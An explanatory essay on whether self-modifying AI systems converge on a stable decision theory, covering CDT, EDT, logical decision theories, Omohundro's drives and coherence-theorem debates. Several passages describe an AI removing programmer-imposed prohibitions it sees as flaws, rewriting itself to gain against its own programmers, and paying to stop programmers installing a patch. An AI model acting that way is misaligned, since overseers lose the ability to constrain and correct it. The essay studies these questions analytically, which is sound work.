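# Do self-modifying AI systems converge on a stable decision theory, and would that help or hinder Friendliness?

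## What does it mean for an AI to choose its own decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule for picking the best available action, given what an agent believes and wants. Philosophers and economists have mostly devised such rules for people, who can do little to change how their own minds work. A computer program with access to its source code and enough skill to rewrite it could also change the code that makes its decisions, and it would use its current decision theory to choose the next one. Researchers concerned with long-term AI safety have asked whether such systems end up with the same decision theory regardless of where their designers start them, and whether that would make it easier or harder to keep their goals good for humans.

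Much of the vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a report for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky uses *seed AI* to mean an AI built to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. The term covers both early systems that blindly mutate pieces of their code and mature ones that can alter any byte of memory they can read. In 2001, the closest existing example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat. Its heuristics were pieces of code that could modify other heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying. Many of the mutations crashed, but Eurisko discarded them and kept running. Yudkowsky considered it a first attempt that fell well short of a seed AI because it had no general intelligence.

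Yudkowsky uses *Friendliness*, with a capital F, to mean that an AI has, and keeps, goals that are good for humans. According to his glossary, a Friendly AI does what people ask as long as nobody else gets hurt, and does not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration. The term describes these results and does not imply any particular internal mechanism, such as a copy of human friendship.

Keeping a decision theory is the difficult part for a seed AI. Yudkowsky argues that a feature of the design survives repeated rewriting only if the AI's model of itself includes the feature and its current goals justify it. If programmers added a prohibition without a reason the AI could accept, the AI would see it as a flaw to correct. He concludes, "You cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." On his account, an AI that already has Friendly goals needs no coercion, because it would expect unFriendly additions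 to its goal system to have unFriendly results and would leave them out.

The same report gives an early illustration of convergence. Suppose a programmer replaces a seed AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and deletes all memory of the fast one. The AI will eventually notice that sorting is slow, look for something better, and return to the fastest method it can find. "Perturb the design, and the design will swiftly return to the norm," Yudkowsky writes. This is persuasive for sorting, because the programmer and the AI measure speed in the same way. A decision theory is a harder case, because it is part of the standard by which the AI judges every change, including changes to the decision theory itself. Yudkowsky recognized this circularity and allowed that some of it may be irreducible. In his account, the goal system as a whole evaluates its own parts and must pass its own evaluation.

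### Two rules for the best action

Most decision theories start from expected utility. To evaluate an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (how much it values that outcome) by the outcome's probability, then adds the results. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, imagines a patient who is 40% confident of having one illness and 60% confident of having another. One medicine has a utility of 9 against the first illness and 3 against the second, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4. A second medicine has utilities of 0 and 10, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the patient should take the second medicine.

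Nothing about swallowing a pill bears on which illness the patient had all along. Where the choice of action does bear on the state of the world, in one way or another, the recipe needs more detail. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the general form:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum runs over every way *w* the world might be, u(w) is the utility of that world, and cr(w : a) is the agent's degree of belief in *w* on the supposition that it does *a*. Decision theories disagree about what "on the supposition" means. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it means ordinary conditional probability, so the best action is the one that would be the best news. In causal decision theory (CDT), it means considering what the action would bring about while holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes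 a good decision as aiming "for the good and not just signs of the good."

The two rules usually lead to the same choice, but they differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take the first alone or both. The second box always holds $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and put $1,000,000 in the first box only if it guessed that the agent would take that box alone.

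| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the first box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, and let utility be proportional to money. For EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

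So EDT takes one box. CDT takes both, because the predictor has already finished and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the first box. If *q* is the agent's probability that the million is there, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *q*. This is a dominance argument. Taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there, so the agent doesn't need to know which is true.

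Both sides accept that people who take one box tend to end up with more money. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem simply rewards irrational behaviour. Meacham finds that reply consistent but weak, since it gives a follower of EDT no reason to change sides. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) adds that the predictor responds only to the decision and not to the reasoning behind it, so two-boxers cannot complain that rational thinking as such is penalised. Nozick himself favoured two boxes, and the debate continues. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds no consensus even on how accurate the predictor is, and sets aside a perfect predictor because nobody could be certain of facing one. It adds that a person facing a 90% accurate predictor might believe he is among the 10% it gets wrong. EDT's arithmetic is not very sensitive to any of this, because with these sums it favours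 one box once the accuracy passes 50.05%.

Newcomb's problem is more realistic for software than for people. Nobody can predict a person as well as the problem requires, but someone with a program's source code can run it and see what it does, and the same program can run in many places. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, consider an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The copy is bound to make the same move as the agent, but neither move causes the other, so causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defection. Both copies defect, and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal reasoning gets the answer wrong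 here. A committed causal decision theorist would reply that defecting is the right choice in an unlucky situation.

Logical decision theories, including updateless decision theory (UDT), are designed for such cases. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their common rule as deciding "as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

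An agent can be copied and can modify itself because it is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside the screen and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff as it, so the world may contain other copies of her, and she can open herself up and improve her parts.

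### Deciding how to decide

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a run of future problems is itself a decision problem. Anyone who holds a decision theory can therefore use it to choose among decision theories and check whether it ranks highest. Meacham makes this test precise using complete strategies, which specify what an agent would do in every decision problem that could arise. The test compares all complete strategies, including that of someone who follows the theory, by the theory's own version of expected utility. If the follower's strategy is among the highest-scoring strategies, the theory is *self-recommending* from that agent's point of view.

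A theory can fail this test for uninteresting reasons, such as an agent's bad memory. An agent who has just seen a coin land heads, and knows she will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it, would rather be someone who always bets on heads than someone who weighs the evidence she will then have. Meacham excludes such cases by considering only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, to keep their present values, and to stick to the rule.

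Both theories still fail, and the counterexample for EDT is a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Once the agent can see what is in the boxes, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so an agent who follows EDT takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty. An agent who takes only the first box whatever she sees will usually get the million dollars, and EDT, applied before the agent sees the boxes, ranks that strategy above following EDT.

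For CDT, Meacham uses a puzzle called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT, she takes them all and ends at −9. A rule of stopping after a hundred pieces would have left her in Eden with nearly the whole apple, so that rule is better than CDT by CDT's own standard.

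Passing the test would not prove much either. Pettigrew notes that a theory that permits every option trivially recommends itself, and that nobody thinks such a theory is correct. Pettigrew also shows that expected utility theory passes when the agent's options are independent of the state of the world. Newcomb's problem violates that condition, so the result does not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

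The philosopher Han-Ti Lin describes a regress that also threatens this kind of choice. Every decision is made in some way, choosing that way is a higher-order decision, and that decision must itself be made in some way. People stop at some point, and Lin's problem is to explain what makes stopping rational. A machine at least has a definite starting point. When it first considers rewriting itself, it judges the rewrite by the procedure its programmers gave it, whether or not that procedure is good.

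### Consistency, stability and fixed points

A self-modifying AI can act on the result of a test that a philosopher does on paper. Its successor may be a new machine or the same machine after a rewrite. An agent is *reflectively consistent* in some respect if it would approve a successor like itself in that respect. It is *reflectively stable* in that respect if it would approve only such successors.

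The standard example of the difference between reflective consistency and reflective stability is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 10, the agent would accept a plan to build another satisficer with an expected utility of 12. It would also accept a plan to build a maximiser, an agent that always chooses the highest expected utility, if that plan had an expected utility of 50. The satisficer is reflectively consistent because it would accept a successor of its own kind, but it is not reflectively stable because it would also accept a different kind. A line of satisficers might last for many generations and then turn into a maximiser simply because the option came up. Meacham's self-recommendation is also closer to consistency than to stability, since it requires only that a theory be among the best by its own standards.

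An AI that values only the number of paperclips in the world has a reflectively stable goal. A successor with some other goal would ordinarily make fewer paperclips, so the AI approves only successors that are paperclip maximisers. But an agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. The same AI will replace its vision system, its planning software or its decision theory if it expects the change to produce more paperclips. A CDT agent with perfectly stable goals may therefore still choose to replace CDT with a different decision theory, called Son-of-CDT in the literature.

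A *fixed point* is a design that would choose to keep itself if it could rewrite itself. In mathematical terms, if a function takes each design to the design it would choose to run next, a fixed point is a design that the function leaves unchanged. Simple arithmetic shows how differently functions can behave when applied repeatedly. If you enter any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the result settles at about 0.739. Squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, but starting at 0.5 leads towards 0, starting at 2 leads to ever larger numbers, and only 1 and −1 lead to 1. Flipping the sign of 5 alternates between −5 and 5 forever. A proof that a decision theory would keep itself is therefore not enough reason to expect an AI that starts with a different one to reach it. Yudkowsky's sorting algorithm behaves like the cosine key, but whether decision theories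 do is an open question. The AI case is also a little more complicated than these examples, because what an agent would choose to become depends on its beliefs and surroundings as well as its design, so a design that would keep itself in one environment may change itself in another.

Whether self-modifying AI systems converge, and whether that would help, depends on three questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether the rewriting ends. It might not, if the AI always finds some advantage in another design, or keeps switching between two. The second is whether different systems end up with the same theory. An AI that starts from CDT and one that starts from EDT could both stop rewriting themselves but settle on different rules. The third is whether the result is good for us. Stability does not ensure that, since a paperclip maximiser can be fully stable. A decision theory,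 as Pettigrew puts it, is agnostic about whether an agent's ends are benevolent or malign, so a Friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser could in principle settle on the same one. Good goals are not enough either. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a system could be more intelligent than any human, have goals that match human interests, and still systematically act badly because it reasons wrongly about what would happen if it acted otherwise.

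## Why would a self-modifying agent replace its own decision procedure?

An agent has a reason to change its decision procedure when that procedure loses it something it values. According to one argument, any agent whose choices waste resources will for this reason modify itself until it maximises expected utility. According to another, agents that already maximise expected utility by following CDT or EDT will also abandon those theories. Together, these arguments are the strongest available case that self-modifying systems converge.

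### Repairing waste

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A goal-seeking system has reason to model and improve its own workings, and in doing so to make its goals explicit as a utility function and bring its behaviour closer to maximising that function. Omohundro (2007) had already stated outright, in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, that such systems converge on a single architecture, which comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

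In *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), a talk version of the argument, Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values", so the argument doesn't depend on what anyone else thinks the system should want. Circular preferences are the simplest case. Suppose an AI prefers running on server A to running on server B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any move it prefers. Starting on C, it pays to move to B, then to A, then back to C. It is now $3 poorer and willing to pay for the same moves again. Moving fees alone would drain its account, even if nobody were trying to exploit it. If the AI can inspect its own code and has any use for money, it has a reason to remove the cycle.

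Omohundro generalises from such cases with the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. On his reading, any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited in this way. A botched rewrite could permanently stop a system from pursuing its goals, so he expects the system to study a change carefully before making it.

A satisficer can turn into a maximiser even without such a leak to repair. It could plan to become a maximiser with the same utility function and beliefs. If any available plan reaches the satisficer's threshold, the maximiser's plan does too, ignoring the resources used by the rewrite and the extra searching. The satisficer can know this without foreseeing which problems its successor will meet, and it has no such guarantee for more modest designs. A maximiser is unlikely to become a satisficer, because it would ordinarily expect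 less from a satisficing successor. If each rewrite had, for illustration, a 5% chance of producing a maximiser, the chance of still having a satisficer after fifty rewrites would be about 8%. But nothing in the satisficer's rule makes it prefer the maximiser, and if it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, it may never consider the option.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, accept a weak form of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI could develop these drives, but find much less support for the strong form, that AI systems very probably would. Omohundro's example is a computer programmed purely to play good chess, which plays better with each step it takes towards becoming a utility maximiser. But no real machine has enough computing power to calculate the expected utility of every action, so it would get only part of the benefit. An agent that began without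 a utility function might also judge the change too dangerous, because a maximiser sacrifices anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function does include. The agent could permanently lose things it values but failed to write down.

They add that an agent open to exploitation in theory may lose very little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. A maximiser would not tolerate small avoidable losses, but an agent that is not yet a maximiser might. Human beings are weak evidence here, since they cannot edit their own preferences and an AI perhaps could. The point about small losses doesn't depend on the human case, though. It implies that the pressure on an agent to repair its decision procedure weakens as its losses shrink, and could disappear well before the agent becomes a maximiser.

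### The dispute over coherence theorems

A more damaging objection concerns the mathematics. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must either behave like an expected utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorem exists. What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

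- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y for it, and some other gamble between them is worse.

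The theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

Thornley focuses on completeness, which he thinks Omohundro overlooked. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference with the extra dollar, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

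Gaps can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar. It has no objection to swapping them for the album, or to then swapping the album for the egg alone, which would leave it a dollar short. Thornley answers that the agent can refuse to choose anything strictly worse, by its own preferences, than something it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it would keep the album rather than accept the egg alone. This rule never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last of them.

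A self-modifying agent can therefore stop these losses in two ways. It can fix an exact rate of exchange between eggs and albums, or it can leave the two unranked and keep a record of the options it has refused. Only the first brings it closer to maximising expected utility. The second may need less computation, since working out a consistent ranking of everything takes a great deal of it. A hasty ranking could also introduce the preference cycles the agent was trying to avoid.

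The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the opposite view in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He finds arguments of this kind compelling for the first three axioms but is more guarded about continuity. His case for completeness assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent is holding the album, it can no longer get the egg with the dollar, so having refused that offer is no reason to refuse the egg now. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the claim about AI is a prediction. An AI with a good memory might follow the rule whether or not doing so is rational.

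Other critics suspected that the dispute was about words. It is easy to prove, for example, that if an agent puts a price on every move between situations, and nobody can profit by leading it around a loop, then its preferences contain no cycles. This theorem draws a conclusion about preferences from the absence of exploitation. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) later presented another, for a world in which the present state and the agent's action determine the next state. Neither theorem is enough for Omohundro's purposes. The first assumes that the agent has a price for every move, which already makes its preferences complete. The second assumes a world without chance, so it cannot show how an agent will weigh probabilities.

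A better reply is that Thornley's rule closes the gaps by itself. Each option the agent turns down restricts its later choices, so the longer it trades, the more it behaves as though it had a full ranking. Thornley grants this, but only for an agent that has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also grants that the most powerful agents may turn out to be close to expected utility maximisers for other reasons. He disputes the claim that a powerful agent that did not start that way would become one to avoid exploitation, and convergence by self-repair depends on that claim. There is a good case for expecting an agent to remove cycles from its preferences, but a much weaker one for expecting it to fill the gaps.

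### A causal reasoner about to meet its copy

Suppose an agent does end up with complete preferences and a utility function. That still leaves its decision theory open, because CDT and EDT both maximise expected utility. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how CDT can count against itself at this point. Their example is again the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, with these payoffs (the agent's first):

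| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once the game has begun, CDT recommends defection. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

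Now move back to a time before the copying, and let the agent rewrite itself if it wishes. Whatever code it has when the copying happens will go into both players, so a rewrite now has causal effects on the copy's move as well as its own. CDT takes both effects into account:

- If the agent keeps CDT, both players defect and it gets 1.
- If it rewrites itself to cooperate with the copy, both players cooperate and it gets 2.

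CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and would do so even if the agent had to give up anything up to 1 unit of utility to make it. The agent decides to stop using CDT in this game by applying CDT to the choice of which code to run. Its values have not changed, and it has not come to doubt CDT.

The tempting payoff of 3 is out of reach, because it requires the two players to act differently and they will run the same code. Random choice doesn't help either. If the code makes each player cooperate with probability *r*, with a separate coin for each, the expected payoff is

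2*r*² + 0 × *r*(1 − *r*) + 3(1 − *r*)*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*)² = 1 + *r*,

which is highest when *r* = 1. Timing, on the other hand, makes all the difference. After the copying, a rewrite would affect only one of the players, and CDT no longer recommends it.

An AI can also gain by rewriting itself when the other player is not an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict that the AI will. An AI that has rewritten itself to cooperate can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, while one that will defect can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, the rewrite is worthwhile if the programmers are more than 75% accurate and it happens early enough to affect their prediction.

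### From single patches to a general rule

An agent could deal with each such case by adding an exception to its code. For instance, before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has made its guess, a CDT agent can compare its present code with an otherwise identical version that takes one box in that problem. Rewriting causes the predictor to put in the million, so the patched code is worth $1,000,000 and the old code $1,000. This patch is not a new decision theory. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) makes the much broader claim that a CDT or EDT agent able to modify itself will choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker "on a large class of problems".

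Timeless decision theory is an early logical decision theory. Agents that follow a logical decision theory choose as if they were setting their algorithm's output, both in themselves and in any copy or prediction of them.

The class of problems must be limited, because some problems would make any agent want to change its decision procedure, however well it reasoned. In Yudkowsky's example, a parent must choose between box A, containing $1,000, and box B, containing $2,000. A superintelligence that can read her thoughts will kill her daughter unless she picks the box whose label comes first alphabetically, and picks it only for that reason, not to save her daughter. An AI facing this problem should rewrite itself to decide alphabetically during the hour of the choice, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a good way to make decisions.

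A *fair problem* is one whose payoff depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how it thinks or is built. Yudkowsky's more exact term is *decision-determined*, which means that one can describe how the problem works without mentioning anything about the agent except the kind of choice it makes in decisions it actually faces at some point in the problem. Newcomb's problem qualifies. Its description mentions the agent's kind of choice twice, when the predictor fills the box and when the agent picks, and two agents that choose alike face the same odds even if one of them chose alphabetically. The predictor may make mistakes, as long as its error rate depends only on the choice. The problem would be unfair if the predictor left the box empty for any agent with CDT in its source code, whatever that agent would choose. The coin clause in Nozick's original version, which leaves the box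 empty if the predictor expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, would also make the problem unfair.

This class includes the *action-determined* problems, in which only the act itself matters and nobody responds to what the agent would do. Choosing between two medicines is an example. No other procedure can outperform CDT on these problems, so a CDT agent that expects to face only these has no reason to replace its procedure.

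Yudkowsky argues for the larger class by constructing an agent called Gloria. In a decision-determined problem, Gloria knows how each kind of choice leads to outcomes and makes the kind with the highest expected utility. By definition, no agent can do better than Gloria on such problems. He then introduces Reena, a CDT agent who can bind herself to a new rule. Looking ahead, Reena sees that adopting a rule will cause both her later act and other people's predictions of it, so she adds up the same consequences that Gloria adds up at the moment of choice. Reena can't rely on a list of patches for particular problems, because she may not know which problem is coming or may land in one without warning. Her best rule is to do whatever Gloria would do in any decision-determined problem. She loses nothing on action-determined problems, because Gloria already behaves like a CDT agent there.

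An EDT agent has a similar reason to change. Yudkowsky's case is a trial in which researchers assign people one of two sodas at random. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with $1,000,000. The other creates a desire for vanilla and comes with nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of earlier participants who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and the figure for vanilla is the same. At the ice cream counter, EDT counts chocolate as very good news:

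- chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Before the sodas are assigned, though, committing to a flavour is no evidence about which soda the agent will get. Committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so an EDT agent that can rewrite itself in advance will make itself choose vanilla, as a timeless decision-maker would. The agent starts where Reena does, looking ahead and caring only about results, and arrives at the same policy.

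Yudkowsky uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to argue that predictors are realistic enough to motivate a redesign. A driver finds a stranded traveller in the desert. In Yudkowsky's figures, the rescue would cost the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the driver will help only if he expects $100 afterwards. The traveller cannot lie convincingly. If he follows CDT, he will have no reason to pay once he is home. The driver can tell, so he leaves the traveller in the desert. The driver is just as selfish as the traveller and has no wish to reward irrationality. An agent that deals with other intelligent agents will meet some that act on predictions of its behaviour.

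Yudkowsky goes further and holds that even a 0.0001 dependence on the agent's disposition makes CDT's calculation wrong. He is right, but the error often doesn't change the agent's choice. If the programmers in the earlier game predicted the AI's move with 70% accuracy, defecting would still have a higher expected payoff than cooperating (1.6 versus 1.4), so the AI would gain nothing by rewriting itself for that game alone. The pressure to self-modify depends on how well others can predict the agent and how much it expects to gain from them.

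Some defenders of CDT accept most of this. In a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce that Yudkowsky quotes, a two-boxer admits that she would be better off as the sort of person who takes one box, but maintains that taking both is rational for someone who isn't that sort of person. Whether she is right, and whether this definition of fairness already assumes that she is wrong, matters more for deciding which theory to accept than for predicting what a machine will do. A two-boxer who wanted only the money would rewrite herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction.

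Yudkowsky concedes that an agent that valued its way of thinking highly enough for its own sake would refuse the rewrite, however much it stood to gain. He also concedes that he knows of no general formal method for comparing the expected utilities of decision algorithms, so the argument can be exact only for particular problems. Gloria also fully understands how her problems work, which a real AI often will not. And an agent that cares only about outcomes will be indifferent between two programs that always make the same choices, even if one is a timeless reasoner and the other is a CDT agent that reliably keeps a resolution. The argument therefore gives such an agent a reason to imitate Gloria's behaviour, but not to prefer her design.

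Doing badly on a problem reflects poorly on an agent's reasoning only if the problem is fair, but a self-modifying AI will respond to every problem it expects to meet, fair or not. Some unfair problems are quite ordinary. A company might refuse to deal with any AI whose code it cannot verify, or a government might license only certain designs, regardless of what those systems would go on to do. An AI that expected such treatment would have the same kind of reason to rewrite itself as the parent with the two boxes, and the design it chose would depend on what the company or government demanded.

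## Do all starting points lead to the same decision theory?

The decision theories that researchers have analysed probably do not all lead to the same one. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will often abandon CDT, but it chooses the replacement using CDT's account of what a rewrite can affect. The replacement therefore behaves differently from an EDT agent's successor and from an agent that follows a logical decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an extension of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, in which CDT recommends a rewrite only before the copy is made.

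### A second chance to rewrite

Their scenario has four steps:

1. At t = 1, the agent can rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2, someone copies it.
3. At t = 3, each copy can rewrite itself.
4. At t = 4, the copies play the prisoner's dilemma once.

At t = 1, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes the agent cooperate, because both players will then run the new code and get 2 each instead of 1. If the agent doesn't make the rewrite then, CDT advises against it at t = 3, even though the agent has the same preferences, expects the same game and could still make the same rewrite. By the same arithmetic as in the game, leaving the code alone is now worth 1 more than rewriting it, whatever the other copy does.

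The copies run the same code and have seen the same things, so either both rewrite themselves and get 2 each, or neither does and they get 1 each. CDT gives weight to cases in which only one copy changes, because one copy's rewrite doesn't cause the other's, but those cases cannot happen.

This kind of reversal can make an agent pay twice. In an example from Arbital, a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the predictor has made its guess, the agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, even if it believed the predictor had foreseen this and left the other box empty.

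In both cases the agent's preferences stay the same while its advice to itself changes. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences alone don't determine what an agent is optimising for. They use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals, the imagined worlds in which it takes each action. CDT constructs them by taking the world at the moment of choice, changing only the action, and working out the effects. As time passes, more of the world falls outside those effects. The agent can still influence the other player's move at t = 1 but not at t = 3, so its optimization target has changed even though its preferences haven't.

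A CDT agent has a reason to stop this drift, because its later choices will be worse by its present standard. According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT at any time *t* recommends that the agent adopt a design that always chooses whatever would have been best by the causal counterfactuals of time *t*. This design does well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after *t*. In problems that began earlier, it does as badly as CDT because it still judges choices by the counterfactuals of time *t*.

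### Son-of-CDT and the 7 a.m. rule

The literature calls this replacement Son-of-CDT. Arbital describes a CDT agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and sums up the result as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am", where LDT stands for logical decision theory. The agent doesn't need to know which problems are coming, since the rule covers all of them:

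| Situation later in the day | Son-of-CDT | Logical decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor scanned the agent at 8 a.m. | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor scanned the agent at 6 a.m. | Two boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a clone from 8 a.m. | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a clone from 6 a.m. | Defects | Cooperates |

The predictor with the earlier scan can foresee the 7 a.m. rewrite, so it knows just as well which program will face the boxes. Similarly, a clone made at 6 a.m. also rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and adopts an identical decision theory. The original agent and this clone then defect against each other, though either would cooperate with a clone made at 8 a.m.

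Clock time is shorthand for causation. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. A prediction made at noon from an old copy of the 6 a.m. code therefore counts as made before the rewrite. Son-of-CDT also defects, at any hour, against a twin too far away for any signal from the rewrite to have reached it.

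Any further agents that Son-of-CDT builds will also treat 7 a.m. as special, so Son-of-CDT is a fixed point, at least in problems that reward agents for what they do. It judges possible successors by the counterfactuals of 7 a.m., and by that standard a successor that takes one box after a 6 a.m. scan gives up $1,000 for nothing.

So even agents that start with the same theory can end up with different ones. Suppose two CDT agents are alike except that one can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and the other only at noon. Predictors scan both at 9 a.m. and offer them boxes in the evening. The early rewriter takes one box and the late rewriter takes two. Neither has a reason to adopt the other's cutoff afterwards, so Son-of-CDT is a family of designs, one for each moment when a CDT agent might first rewrite itself.

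Some people expect a thoughtful causal reasoner to do better. In the comments on *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an essay that argues against CDT, a commenter called Dweomite imagines two firm believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who hear about Newcomb's problem and decide to commit in advance to a good strategy for all such problems. After much mathematics, they arrive at something very like a logical decision theory, without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replies that they would arrive at Son-of-CDT instead, and would still take both boxes if the predictor had made its guess before their conversation, even if it had foreseen how the conversation would end.

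In the same comments, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of a CDT agent as not caring about events outside its causal future. As time passes, more events drop out of that future, and the agent in effect loses part of its values. Becoming Son-of-CDT prevents further losses but doesn't restore earlier ones, because the agent no longer cares about those events when it rewrites itself.

### Blackmail based on old code

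Soares and Fallenstein use a problem called *Retro Blackmail* to show why the cutoff matters. An honest researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code and can predict AI systems perfectly from their code. The researcher could release a virus that would cost both the AI and the researcher $150 million each unless the AI paid $100 million to deactivate it. Because the researcher also stands to lose, they will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this, and it can rewrite itself to refuse to pay after the researcher has obtained the code but before they decide whether to release the virus. The researcher takes that opportunity into account when predicting what the AI will do.

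The researcher makes the prediction by working out what the original code would do, including whether it would install the patch. The AI's losses are:

| | Researcher predicts that the code installs the patch | Researcher predicts that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI installs the patch | $0 (no virus) | $150 million |
| AI declines the patch | $0 (no virus) | $100 million |

The AI's rewrite has no causal effect on what the researcher concludes from the old code, so CDT holds the column fixed. Declining the patch is then never worse than installing it and sometimes saves $50 million. But the AI is itself running that code, and the researcher predicts it correctly, so only two of the four results can happen. Either the AI installs the patch and loses nothing, or it declines and loses $100 million. A CDT agent declines, the researcher foresees this and releases the virus, and the agent pays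 the $100 million.

CDT can even recommend paying to stay vulnerable. Suppose the AI's programmers are about to install the patch. If the AI thinks the virus will come with probability *p*, CDT puts the patch's expected cost at *p* × $50 million, and the AI will pay up to that amount to prevent the installation. Soares and Fallenstein note that *p* can consistently be 1, in which case the AI would pay $49 million. With the $100 million for the researcher, the total is $149 million, less than the $150 million it expects to lose if it has the patch.

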